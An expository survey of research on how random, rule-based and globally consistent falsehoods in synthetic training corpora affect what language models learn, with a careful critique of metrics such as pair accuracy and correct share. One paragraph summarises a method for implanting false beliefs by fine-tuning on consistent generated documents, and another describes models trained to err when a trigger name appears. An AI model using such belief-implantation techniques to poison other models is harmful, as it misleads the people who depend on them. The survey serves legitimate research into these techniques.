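# Random, systematic and globally consistent falsehoods in synthetic training corpora

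## Three kinds of falsehood and how they are built into a corpus

A synthetic training corpus is text that a computer program writes so that researchers can train a language model on it and study the result. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on very large ones. Those large models learn mostly from the web, where correct statements are mixed with mistakes, myths and lies, and nobody has a complete list of which are which. But the program that writes a synthetic corpus, called the generator, starts from facts that the researchers have fixed and records whether each statement agrees with them.

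Researchers can use such a corpus to study whether anything favours the true answers when a model reads both true and false answers to the same questions. This is hard to study with web text. The result depends largely on how the false answers relate to one another.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a corpus that several later groups have copied or adapted. They wanted to test whether a model can answer questions about facts it has read, but a web-trained model might already have seen the questions. So they generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. Each biography gives six facts, and each sentence uses one of about fifty templates. Their corpus contains no falsehoods, but other researchers have added them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*,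 give another reason to use invented worlds. In natural text, truth correlates with style, topic and frequency, so a model that appears to separate true sentences from false ones may only be separating encyclopedias from internet forums.

### Learning by predicting the next token

The model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some small experiments, single characters. During training, it is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. This is zero when p is 1 and large when p is close to 0. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

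Suppose a question appears a hundred times in the corpus, sixty times with one answer and forty times with another. If the model gives the more common answer probability p, the average penalty is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. This minimum depends only on how often each answer appears, whether or not it is true. Frequency matching means giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the training text, and it is the best possible prediction for a question the model has seen often enough.

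Any further advantage for the truth must come from connections between questions. One rule that yields thousands of answers should be easier for a model to fit than thousands of unrelated answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) took this idea from data compression theory and designed the most direct experiments on the structure of falsehood around it. However, both attempts to show the effect of compression measured something else.

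The length of training matters too. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on generated biographies and found that the models first learn how common each answer is overall, then stall, and only later learn which answer belongs to which person. Testing a model during the stall will reveal no trace of any individual fact, true or false.

### One road, three ways to lie about it

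Towns A, B and C lie in that order along a straight road. B is 1 mile from A and C is 2 miles from B, so C is 3 miles from A. A reader who has never seen the road can still check whether any set of stated distances is consistent, because the distances from A to B and from B to C must add up to the distance from A to C.

| What the corpus gives | AB | BC | AC | AB + BC | Do the legs add up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
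| The true distances | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Arbitrary numbers | 7 | 4 | 2 | 11 | no |
| Every distance plus 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | no |
| Every distance doubled | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | yes |

The arbitrary numbers are random falsehoods. The generator draws each wrong answer at random from many, so knowing the question doesn't help to predict which one it will draw. Three random numbers could add up by luck, but they rarely will when there are many numbers to draw from.

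Fixed-rule falsehoods come from applying the same rule every time, such as "add 1 to every distance." Anyone who has spotted the rule can predict the wrong answer to a question they have never seen. The answers still contradict one another, because the rule adds a mile to each leg of a road but only one mile to the whole road. If the legs are really 1 and 2 miles long, the false answers give them as 2 and 3 miles, which add up to 5, but give the whole road as 4.

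Doubling is also a fixed rule, and the doubled distances pass the check. Any other multiplier would pass too, however many towns were added, because multiplying every term of a correct sum leaves the sum correct. The doubled distances are a globally consistent falsehood, meaning a set of false statements that could all be true together. A road with those distances could exist, unlike one with the distances 2, 3 and 4.

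So falsehoods can follow a consistent rule from question to question without describing a consistent world. It is also possible for false distances to fit together when no simple rule produces them from the true ones. Suppose the true distances are 1, 2 and 3 miles, and a corpus places B five miles from A and C one mile beyond B. The false distances of 5, 1 and 6 miles are consistent with each other, but no simple rule turns 1, 2 and 3 into them. To produce such falsehoods, a designer first invents the false road and then calculates the distances from it.

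A cross-check also requires overlapping statements. If the corpus never mentions the distance from A to C, the "add 1" rule produces no contradiction. Zucchet and colleagues chose biographies partly because no fact in them follows from any other, which let the researchers measure recall separately from reasoning. In such a corpus, a false birthplace can contradict only another statement of the same person's birthplace, so a fixed-rule falsehood is no different from a globally consistent one.

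### The same three kinds in actual corpora

Ravfogel and colleagues create a random falsehood by replacing the correct answer with a uniform draw from every answer in their toy world, 512 by default. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real errors come from a narrower range (a false capital, for example, is still a place). Krestnikov's random errors are closer to human slips. The generator writes a step-by-step solution to a maths problem, checks it with algebra software, and then writes a second version with a plausible miscalculation, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. Problems in that corpus have an average of twelve possible wrong versions each.

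Krestnikov's other main condition is called "coherent", meaning that the generator applies one false rule to every problem of a given type. For multiplying out brackets, the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which leaves the last term unmultiplied. It gives 10 for 2(3 + 4) but 11 for 2(4 + 3), although the two expressions are equal. The name can mislead because, as in the add-1 case, the rule gives a predictable answer to each question, but its answers to different questions can contradict each other.

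Krestnikov also trained small models on wrong rules that openly contradict each other. Addition overshoots by one and subtraction undershoots by two, so adding 3 to a number and then subtracting 3 does not return the original number. Those models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one in 49.0% of pairs, against 47.2% under the ordinary "coherent" rules. Both figures are close to the 50% expected by chance, so at this size (3.5 million parameters) the contradiction seems to have done little to help the models prefer correct answers.

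*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed rule with a different effect. Each operator in its arithmetic corpus has one true meaning and one false meaning, so op(3, 2) equals 5 if the operator adds and 1 if it subtracts. Simulated speakers differ in how often they use the true meaning. Because the operator is an arbitrary symbol, it could just as well mean subtraction as addition, so the false equations for that operator can all be consistent with one another.

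Research on mislabelled training data for image classifiers makes a similar distinction between random and predictable errors. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) contrasts symmetric noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, with pair noise, where most wrong labels for a class go to one related class. Pair noise is harder, which the paper attributes to the wrong labels looking plausible. The parallel is loose because a wrong answer can be predictable without being plausible.

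Building a whole consistent world takes more work, because changing one fact requires changing others. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also require an edit to Beethoven's article, since the two may have met in 1787. Its generator avoids such edits by inventing everything. It creates family trees, assigns birth dates that fit them, and uses a logic program to derive the answer to every question from the stored facts. When the researchers let a language model write the articles, it introduced factual errors, so they went back to fixed templates. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, keeping the relations among real facts and changing the names throughout. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto has to become the University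 of Metrovale.

Both groups built their worlds to test reasoning, and the people they invented don't contradict any facts about real people. An alternative world acts as a falsehood only if the same questions have different answers in it than in the true world. Krestnikov tried something of this kind with Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". But renaming can produce true sentences, since those two swaps turn "Paris is the capital of France" into "Tokyo is the capital of Japan".

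Consistency across documents also matters when researchers try to make a model believe something false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes further training existing models on generated documents that all assume the same falsehood. The experimenters started with poor documents, which contained contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had another model revise them in different respects. Making the documents more consistent with the false story and more direct in asserting it strengthened the implanted belief considerably. Making them look more credible had less effect.

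### What it means to recover the truth

The claim that a model "can recover the truth" from a mixed corpus can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that the model gives the truth more probability, which is a claim about its output. Krestnikov measures this in two ways. Pair accuracy is how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one sampled wrong answer. The correct share is the correct answer's fraction of the total probability the model gives to all the answers the generator could write.

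A model may represent true and false text differently, whatever it outputs. To test this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Ravfogel and colleagues found that their small model memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training batches, but that true and false sequences became separable in its activations only after about 7,500. In their corpus the true answer is also the most common one, so the probe may be detecting agreement with the most common answer rather than truth.

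A model trained to give wrong answers can still represent the right ones internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even when a model gave the wrong answer, probes could usually read the right one from its middle layers.

A probe of this kind needs labelled examples. In the most demanding sense of "recoverable", some procedure could identify the true statements without any labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) reports that when wrongly answered questions were put at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while a label-free method held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete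 Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which some other feature stands out more than truth, or in which true and false examples are unbalanced, and no technique they tried was reliable on them. Even a procedure that sorted the statements about the doubled road into two internally consistent sets might have no way to tell which set describes the actual road.

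### What a designer has to hold equal

An experiment on the structure of falsehood works only if true and false text do not differ in any other way that could influence the model. A model will favor the more common answer whether or not it is true, so in Krestnikov's main corpora each of 5,000 problems appears exactly twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. The format must match too. If correct solutions showed three steps and wrong ones two, the model could tell them apart by the number of steps. *Layer of Truth* (2025) notes that existing fact-checking datasets lack matched true and false versions of the same claim, so it builds its own by pairing each verified fact with one plausible wrong alternative.

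Answer length is easier to overlook. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token can only lower it. Krestnikov's "coherent" wrong answers were on average 0.58 characters shorter than the correct ones. This difference helped lower the smallest model's correct share to 43.5%, where frequency matching would give 50%. Among problems with answers of equal length, the share was 46.7%. An earlier draft attributed the shortfall to the simplicity of the false rules, an explanation Krestnikov has since withdrawn.

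Style matters most when the model has already been trained on a lot of ordinary text. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) further trained such a model on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, written in different styles. The model favoured newspaper style over novelistic style in 63.9% of comparisons, and correct spelling over bad spelling in 59.5%. Between newspaper and scientific report it was about even, at 50.3%. Neither biography in a pair was truer than the other, so if a designer had written the truths as news and the falsehoods as fiction, the model's preference for newspaper style would have looked like a preference for truth.

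The number of possible wrong answers is harder to equalise. A fixed rule gives one wrong answer per question, while a random error can take a dozen forms. A model that splits its probability among a dozen wrong answers gives each a low probability compared with the single correct one, even if it has no preference for the truth.

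## How to measure whether a trained model prefers the truth

Researchers usually use pair accuracy to test whether a model prefers the truth. This is the percentage of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one sampled wrong answer. It is easy to measure, but a model with no preference for truth can score close to 100%.

Suppose half the texts that answer a question give the right answer, and the other half are split equally among five wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. The right answer is five times as likely as any wrong answer it is compared with, so pair accuracy is 100%. But if answers were sampled from these probabilities, the model would be wrong half the time.

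With N wrong answers, each gets a probability of 0.5/N, which is less than the correct answer's 0.5 whenever N is 2 or more. With one wrong answer, the two probabilities are equal and small errors in the model's estimates decide each comparison, so pair accuracy is around 50%. Pair accuracy can therefore go from 50% to 100% without a change in the amount of falsehood in the corpus.

Pair accuracy can be perfect even when the right answer has less than half the probability. If the right answer has probability c and N wrong answers share the rest equally, it is more likely than each of them when c is greater than 1/(N + 1). With ten wrong answers, that threshold is about 9%, so a model could be wrong nine times out of ten and still rank the right answer above each wrong one.

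An early version of Krestnikov's paper reported 67% pair accuracy for models trained on a corpus in which only one solution in ten was correct and the errors were random. It interpreted this as a preference for truth that persisted even when most solutions were wrong. But if a dozen wrong versions of a solution are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.075, compared with 0.1 for the correct one, so a model could rank the correct solution higher just by matching frequencies.

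### The choice of wrong answer

Pair accuracy also depends on which wrong answers the researcher uses. In an early exploratory experiment, Krestnikov invented a world of animals, plants, minerals and potions, with rules such as "a crystal hotter than 150 degrees glows". Half the training examples gave a false outcome, which the generator picked at random from two alternatives. When the test used those same alternatives, the models gave the true outcome a higher probability in only 39.8% of pairs. When it used wrong outcomes drawn at random, the same models scored 97.3%. The higher score probably reflects little more than the models having learned which outcomes occur in the corpus.

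The 39.8% result is odd, because frequency matching should have put the truth ahead there too. Krestnikov suggested that the two alternatives compete with the truth together, but pair accuracy compares the truth with one alternative at a time. Something else about the sentences, perhaps their length or wording, may have favoured the false ones.

A model can score above 50% even when its corpus contains no correct answers. Krestnikov trained some models only on two random wrong solutions to each problem. These models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than a sampled wrong one in 54–60% of pairs, depending on model size. In most of those pairs, the model had probably never read the sampled wrong solution either, so the test compared two unfamiliar strings. Krestnikov thought that correct solutions might have simpler numbers or be shorter, and presented the result as needing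 further controls.

### The correct share

The correct share avoids the problem of divided falsehoods by adding all the wrong answers together:

correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + … + P(wrong N)]

In the example with five wrong answers, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5. With ten, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, so the number of wrong answers makes no difference to a model that matches frequencies.

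In Krestnikov's main corpora, each problem has one correct and one corrupted solution, so a frequency-matching model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5. The wrong answers together get the other 0.5, whether the model gives it all to the corrupted solution it read or spreads it over other errors the generator might have made. The correct share is therefore exactly 0.5, and a score reliably above that would show some further preference for truth.

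Krestnikov measures the share in these corpora on the training problems, because the 0.500 is exact only there. For a problem outside the training data, the model has no frequencies to match, and the prediction depends on how the model generalises from other problems.

To calculate the share, the researcher needs a list of every wrong answer the generator could have written, which is possible because the generator is a program. If it uses one false rule, the list contains only the answer that rule produces. If it uses several rules, the researcher applies each of them to the problem. If it makes random errors, the researcher works through all the possible slips. Two slips that lead to the same text must count as one answer, or that answer's probability would be added to the total twice.

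The researcher then puts each complete solution after the question, multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the solution's tokens, and adds up the results. The calculation excludes anything outside the list, so a model could give most of its probability to gibberish and still have a correct share of 0.5. The share therefore does not measure how good the model is at maths.

Most text doesn't come with a list of possible wrong answers. Krestnikov reports only pair accuracy for a 490-million-parameter model trained on filtered web text with maths problems mixed in. The paper doesn't list the wrong answers for this model, and it labels the figures as descriptive.

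TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions, has two multiple-choice scores that differ in a similar way. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), a paper on reducing false output from language models, describes MC1 as the percentage of questions on which the model gives the one true option a higher probability than every other option, and MC2 as the total probability of the listed true answers after normalisation. *TruthFlow* (2025) gives a formula for MC2 that divides the total probability of the true answers by the total for all the listed answers, true and false. MC2 therefore has the same form as the correct share.

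The frequency-matching model with five wrong answers would still get full marks on MC1, which looks stricter than pair accuracy because the truth has to score higher than every wrong option. MC2 would give that model 0.5 if all five were on the list. A synthetic corpus makes it possible to calculate what frequency matching would score. This can't be done for a web-trained model, because nobody knows how often each answer appeared in its training text.

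### What happens when a second false rule is added

Krestnikov's multi-rule experiment shows how far apart the two measures can be. Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, and the other half follow false rules. When a problem type has more than one false rule, the generator picks one at random.

With one false rule, pair accuracy was 47.0% and the correct share was 47.9%. With two, pair accuracy rose to 79.1%, while the correct share barely changed, at 47.8%. The models gave false answers about as much total probability as before, but it was now split between two answers, so the correct answer was more often the more probable one in a pair.

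The correct share barely changed between one false rule and two, which is what frequency matching predicts. If the models had learned nothing and had given every listed answer the same probability, the share would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported results for up to ten rules, using models with 3.5 million parameters. Its figures for one and two rules differ slightly from those in the current version.

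| False rules | Frequency of each wrong answer | Correct answer's lead over each | Pair accuracy, March 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | none | 46.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 2 times as likely | 77.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 3 times | 82.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 5 times | 84.8% |
| 10 | 5% | 10 times | 88.3% |

A perfect frequency matcher would reach 100% pair accuracy with as few as two rules. A small model's estimates are rough and sometimes wrong by more than a factor of two. They are less often wrong by a factor of ten, so it makes sense that pair accuracy keeps rising as the wrong answers become rarer.

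### What the first version concluded

The March version interpreted the jump in pair accuracy as a return of the preference for truth. It argued that a single false rule is as easy to compress as the true one, but that with N false rules the model must also store which rule applies to each problem. This takes log N extra bits per problem, which was supposed to push the model towards the correct answers.

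Frequency matching also produces a log N. If the correct answer is N times as likely as each wrong one, the difference between their log-probabilities is log N. Both explanations therefore predict that pair accuracy will rise as the generator uses more rules. They differ in what they predict for the correct share, which should rise if the model is moving towards the truth and stay the same if the false half is only being divided among more wrong answers. The correct share did not change when the second rule was added, and the current version of the paper withdraws the claim that two competing rules restore a preference for truth.

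Krestnikov has also dropped the idea that the smallest models scored below 50% because the false rules were simpler than the true ones. At least part of that shortfall came from the length of the answers.

### Why a low score may not be a preference for falsehood

A real model penalizes longer answers slightly. Even when the earlier characters have identified the answer, it gives each remaining character a probability below 1, and these probabilities multiply. A perfect frequency matcher would give those characters a probability of 1, so length would have no effect. Suppose two answers are equally common, but the correct one has an extra character, which the model gives a probability of 0.9. The correct answer then has 0.9 times the probability of the wrong one, and the correct share falls from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or 47.4%.

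In this way, an average length difference of only about half a character could account for roughly half of the smallest model's shortfall. Krestnikov dismissed the problem in an earlier version of the paper because matching the lengths changed pair accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

Some researchers divide an answer's log-probability by its length to remove this bias. The resulting scores can be used to rank answers, but they are no longer probabilities of whole answers, so adding them up wouldn't give a correct share. MC2, as *TruthFlow* calculates it, uses the probabilities of whole answers, so it has the same length bias.

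A small model also gives some probability to wrong answers that it has never seen. Krestnikov measured this leakage by training models on a corpus with no false solutions. The correct share was 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model but only 64.1% for the 3.5-million-parameter model. More than a third of the probability that the smaller model gave to the listed answers went to errors that never appeared in its training text. Presumably it had not learned to do the calculations reliably and spread probability across similar-looking results.

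Adding the missing 36 points to the small model's score on a mixed corpus would be the wrong way to correct for this. If there is only one wrong answer, the correct answer loses some probability to it and gains some from it. If the two amounts are equal, the correct answer's share stays at 50%.

With a dozen wrong answers, most of the probability that leaks from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers, so the correct answer gets little back for what it loses. In the extreme case, a model that can't tell the answers apart gives all thirteen the same probability, and the correct share is 1/13, or 7.7%. The share is low because there are more wrong answers than correct ones, not because the model prefers falsehood.

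A share below 50% can come from a model's inability to do the task, and the number of possible wrong answers affects how low the share can fall. A natural check is how well a model of the same size does on a clean corpus. If it scores 99.7% there, leakage can't explain much of a shortfall on a mixed corpus, but a shortfall of several points is weak evidence of any preference when the clean score is only 64.1%.

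A score of exactly 50% can also be ambiguous, because when there is only one wrong answer, a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly and a model that has learned nothing both score 50%. Adding a second false rule helps to distinguish them, because the model that has learned nothing would then drop to 33%. Scores well above 50% are easier to interpret, since failure to learn and leakage mostly lower the score. A difference in length could still produce a high score if the correct answers were shorter.

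### Letting the model write its own answer

All of these measures use answers that the researcher supplies. Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions and checked those solutions with algebra software. The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token. In an earlier version of the paper, models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training on random errors, and 35.6% after training on a single false rule.

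Greedy decoding has much the same weakness as pair accuracy, so this result adds little independent support. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely option, however small its lead. A model that gives a probability of 0.5 to the truth and 0.1 to each of five wrong answers will normally write the truth every time, while a model that gives 0.5 to the truth and 0.5 to one wrong answer could write either. From frequency matching alone, we would therefore expect more correct solutions from the models trained on random errors, even if neither group preferred the truth.

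Greedy decoding can also make a model look worse than it is, because it picks the most likely token at each step rather than the most likely whole answer. Suppose a model that writes one character at a time gives the correct answer, 15, a probability of 0.4, and gives the wrong answers 21, 23 and 27 a probability of 0.2 each. Although 15 is twice as likely as any other answer, the most likely first character is 2, with a total probability of 0.6, so the model writes 2 and can no longer reach 15.

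Writing a solution also takes more skill than ranking two finished ones. The 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 79.5% of the differentiation problems but none of the multi-step arithmetic problems, although they were good at telling correct from wrong arithmetic in pairs. Krestnikov attributes the arithmetic failures to the difficulty of carrying digits through a long calculation. A wrong solution might come from the false rule or from an ordinary slip, and the percentage of correct solutions doesn't distinguish between them.

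Researchers could instead sample each token with the probability the model gives it. A frequency-matching model would then write the correct answer half the time, no matter how many different wrong answers made up the other half. This method would require many samples per problem, and mistakes that appear nowhere in the corpus would still lower the model's score.

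## Random falsehoods

Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and 20% of the texts that answer it give the true one. If the other 80% are spread evenly over the 99 wrong answers, each wrong answer appears in about 0.8% of the texts. The true answer is then about 25 times as common as any one wrong answer, even though 80% of the texts are wrong.

If the question is yes/no and again only 20% of the texts are correct, the wrong answer is four times as common as the true one. Randomness helps the true answer only when errors can be spread over many wrong answers, and here all the incorrect texts give the same one, even if chance decides which texts are incorrect.

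If a question has K possible answers and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, the true answer stays the most common as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the texts are wrong. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy at any error rate below this limit, given enough data.

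Real training runs have limited data and can fail even when most labels are correct. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning three language models to label reviews as positive or negative, after flipping some of the training labels. With 40% flipped, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2, from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2, and from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2, a much larger model.

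### Errors that average out across questions

Errors can also average out when each question appears only once, provided that one rule answers all the questions. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. The official searches travellers' luggage and records who was smuggling. Each record has the same probability η, less than one half, of being wrong, independently of the others. The official has a finite list of candidate rules and chooses the one that disagrees with the fewest records.

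Suppose a candidate rule misjudges a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with a record if the rule is wrong and the record right, or the other way round:

rate of disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

For the true rule, d is zero, so it disagrees with the records at rate η. Any other rule's rate is higher by d(1 − 2η). If 40% of the records are wrong, the true rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule that misjudges one traveller in ten disagrees with 42%. The official needs many records to detect a difference of two percentage points, and more as η approaches one half, where the difference disappears. When η is above one half, the exact opposite of the true rule fits the records better than the true rule does.

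The official doesn't need to know η in advance, because the lowest rate of disagreement on the list is an estimate of it. But Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with that rate is NP-complete even for a very simple class of rules, so no known method is always fast.

They also show that if some examples are more prone to error than others, a false rule can fit the labels better than the true one, even when most of the labels are right. Suppose there are two kinds of item and the correct label for both is "yes". The rare kind makes up 10% of examples and has the wrong label 60% of the time. The common kind makes up the other 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but the false rule "only the common kind is a yes" disagrees with 47.2%.

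### Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

Neural networks can tolerate a large amount of random error in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 randomly labelled copies for each correctly labelled image. About ten of those 100 get the right label by chance, so the right digit has about 11 labels out of 101 and each wrong digit has about ten. At that noise level, the best network still classified 91% of test images correctly.

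The networks also did well on harder images with less label noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was above 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the right class was among the network's top five predictions more than 70% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues explain this by the way the training algorithm averages its adjustments over a batch of images. Random labels push the network in different directions, so their effects roughly cancel out, while the slightly more frequent correct labels push it in the same direction each time. Larger batches made the networks more robust, as this explanation predicts.

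The experiments added noise while keeping the number of clean labels fixed. In practice, a noisier dataset often has fewer clean labels too, and the networks needed more clean labels as the noise grew. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels per clean label, and about 10,000 with fifty.

The researchers also tried uneven noise. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, they made one wrong digit increasingly common until it was as frequent as the right digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two digits were almost equally common. The results were similar whether or not the favoured wrong digit was one that networks easily confuse with the right one.

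Uneven noise did more harm than uniform noise in a recent experiment on text. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) trained a model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Replacing 20% of the labels with randomly chosen wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the wrong option that the model most readily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. These are single runs, and they don't show whether the extra damage came from concentrating the errors or from choosing confusable ones. The right label was still the most common in both cases, so neither kind of noise should have changed the model's top choice with unlimited data, but the training set had only 2,818 examples.

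### Errors inside a worked solution

Errors within a single text can be independent, or one can cause the next. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, further trained a 410-million-parameter language model on additions worked out digit by digit. In one condition, they made the errors independent by finishing each calculation correctly and then changing digits at random. The model still learned to add perfectly when they changed 70% of the digits in every example, and failed only at 90%.

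The (K − 1)/K limit would explain why it failed there. If a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, the right digit appears 30% of the time and each wrong one about 8% when 70% of digits are changed. When 90% are changed, all ten digits are equally common, so their frequencies no longer show which is right.

In another condition, the program made its mistakes during the calculation, and later steps built on them. This noise did more damage than isolated errors, even at lower levels. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that after an isolated error, the model can still predict the next step from earlier ones, but when later steps build on an error, all of them are unreliable.

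### Fresh errors and repeated errors

A generator can draw a new wrong answer every time a fact comes up, or it can draw one and repeat it. Suppose most of the texts about an invented person give the wrong birthday. If each wrong text has its own randomly chosen date, the true date can easily be the most common. If the generator picks one wrong date at random and uses it in every wrong text, that date is more common than the true one.

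A model can learn a random falsehood as though it were a fact. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no pattern to learn, and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing a falsehood picked at random from 100 options takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which by this estimate is less than the capacity of two parameters.

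A model may override a repeated error if a rule connects the questions. Doshi, Das and colleagues (*To grok or not to grok*, 2023) trained small networks on addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If it wraps at 97, for example, 90 + 10 equals 3. In one setting, the networks trained on half of all possible sums, and 35% of those had random answers that stayed the same throughout training. The networks reproduced the wrong answers they had seen and got nearly all the unseen sums right, so they had learned the rule and memorised the exceptions.

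The researchers then added weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling a network's parameters towards zero. With enough weight decay, the networks gave the right answer even to sums that had appeared in training only with a wrong answer. They could not have found the right answers by counting how often each answer appeared for those sums, so they must have used the rule. An invented person's birthday could not be corrected in this way, because it doesn't follow from any rule.

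### The most common answer is not always a favoured one

When a model gives the right answer after reading mostly wrong ones, it may only be choosing the most common answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model that reproduces the mixture of its sources' answers cannot do better on average than the best of them. If it always picks the most likely answer instead, it can do better, because independent errors rarely make a wrong answer the most likely one.

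Researchers tested this with chess. At a temperature setting of 1, a model samples moves from its probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely move. A model trained only on games between players rated 1000 or below played at a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was near 0. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same gap with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts and each with its own randomly chosen errors. A GPT-2 model further trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token, but close to 20% at temperature 1. The model had learned how common each answer was, and its probabilities showed little sign of any additional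 preference for true answers.

### Do models favour the truth beyond its frequency?

In Krestnikov's main corpus, correct solutions and random errors are equally common, so frequency matching would score 50%. The second corpus comes from a different generator and gives each problem either a correct solution or a wrong one. Frequency matching would score 50% there too.

| Parameters | Correct share, main corpus | Correct share, second corpus |
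| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions get about nine points more than expected from their frequency in both corpora. The same models' pair accuracy on the main corpus was 87.4%, or 37 points above chance, which makes the preference look about four times as large.

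The smaller models' results are harder to interpret. The main corpus has about twelve possible wrong solutions per problem and the second has five or six, so any probability a model gives to unseen errors should lower its score more on the main corpus. This probably explains much of the 18.6%. It is a less obvious explanation for the 44.1% at 26 million parameters, since a model of that size scored 97.3% after training on a related corpus with no errors. Krestnikov has no such score for the main corpus, and claims no preference there below 86 million parameters.

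The errors in the main corpus are repeated. Training covered about 41 million characters, or roughly 4,100 for each of the 10,000 solutions, and a typical solution is far shorter, so the models must have read each wrong solution many times. Even so, the largest model had only partly memorised them. Krestnikov's averages imply that it gave roughly 17% of the listed probability to the wrong solution it had read and 24% to wrong solutions it had never seen.

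The preference did not grow in larger models. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on a bigger corpus and tested them on new problems. They scored between 54.5% and 56.8% correct, with no clear trend. Leakage was small at these sizes, since models trained on text without errors scored at least 96%. But training covered less than half of the corpus, and longer training might change the result. The type of network may also matter. Two runs of an older design with 413 million parameters scored 52.3% and 50.1%.

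Krestnikov also varied the number of wrong solutions per problem, using the 86-million-parameter model. All the solutions to a problem were equally common, so the correct one was never the most common.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Frequency matching | Correct share | Correct share, answers of equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
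| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The correct share is higher than frequency matching would give in every row, which is the best evidence that a model can favour the truth for some reason other than how common it is. The margin seems to widen from 6 points to 16 as errors are added, but it widens only from 7 to 11 among answers of equal length, and each condition had only two runs. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference does not shrink. The preference is far too weak to overcome the errors. With four wrong solutions per problem, the model gives the wrong solutions a combined 64% of the probability.

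The source of this preference is unclear, as neither of Krestnikov's attempts to trace it to compression succeeded. It may persist partly because it adds so little to the model's training loss. If right and wrong solutions are equally common, a model that splits its probability 59 to 41 instead of 50 to 50 raises its average loss on that choice from 0.693 to only 0.710, using natural logarithms. Training therefore does little to correct the imbalance.

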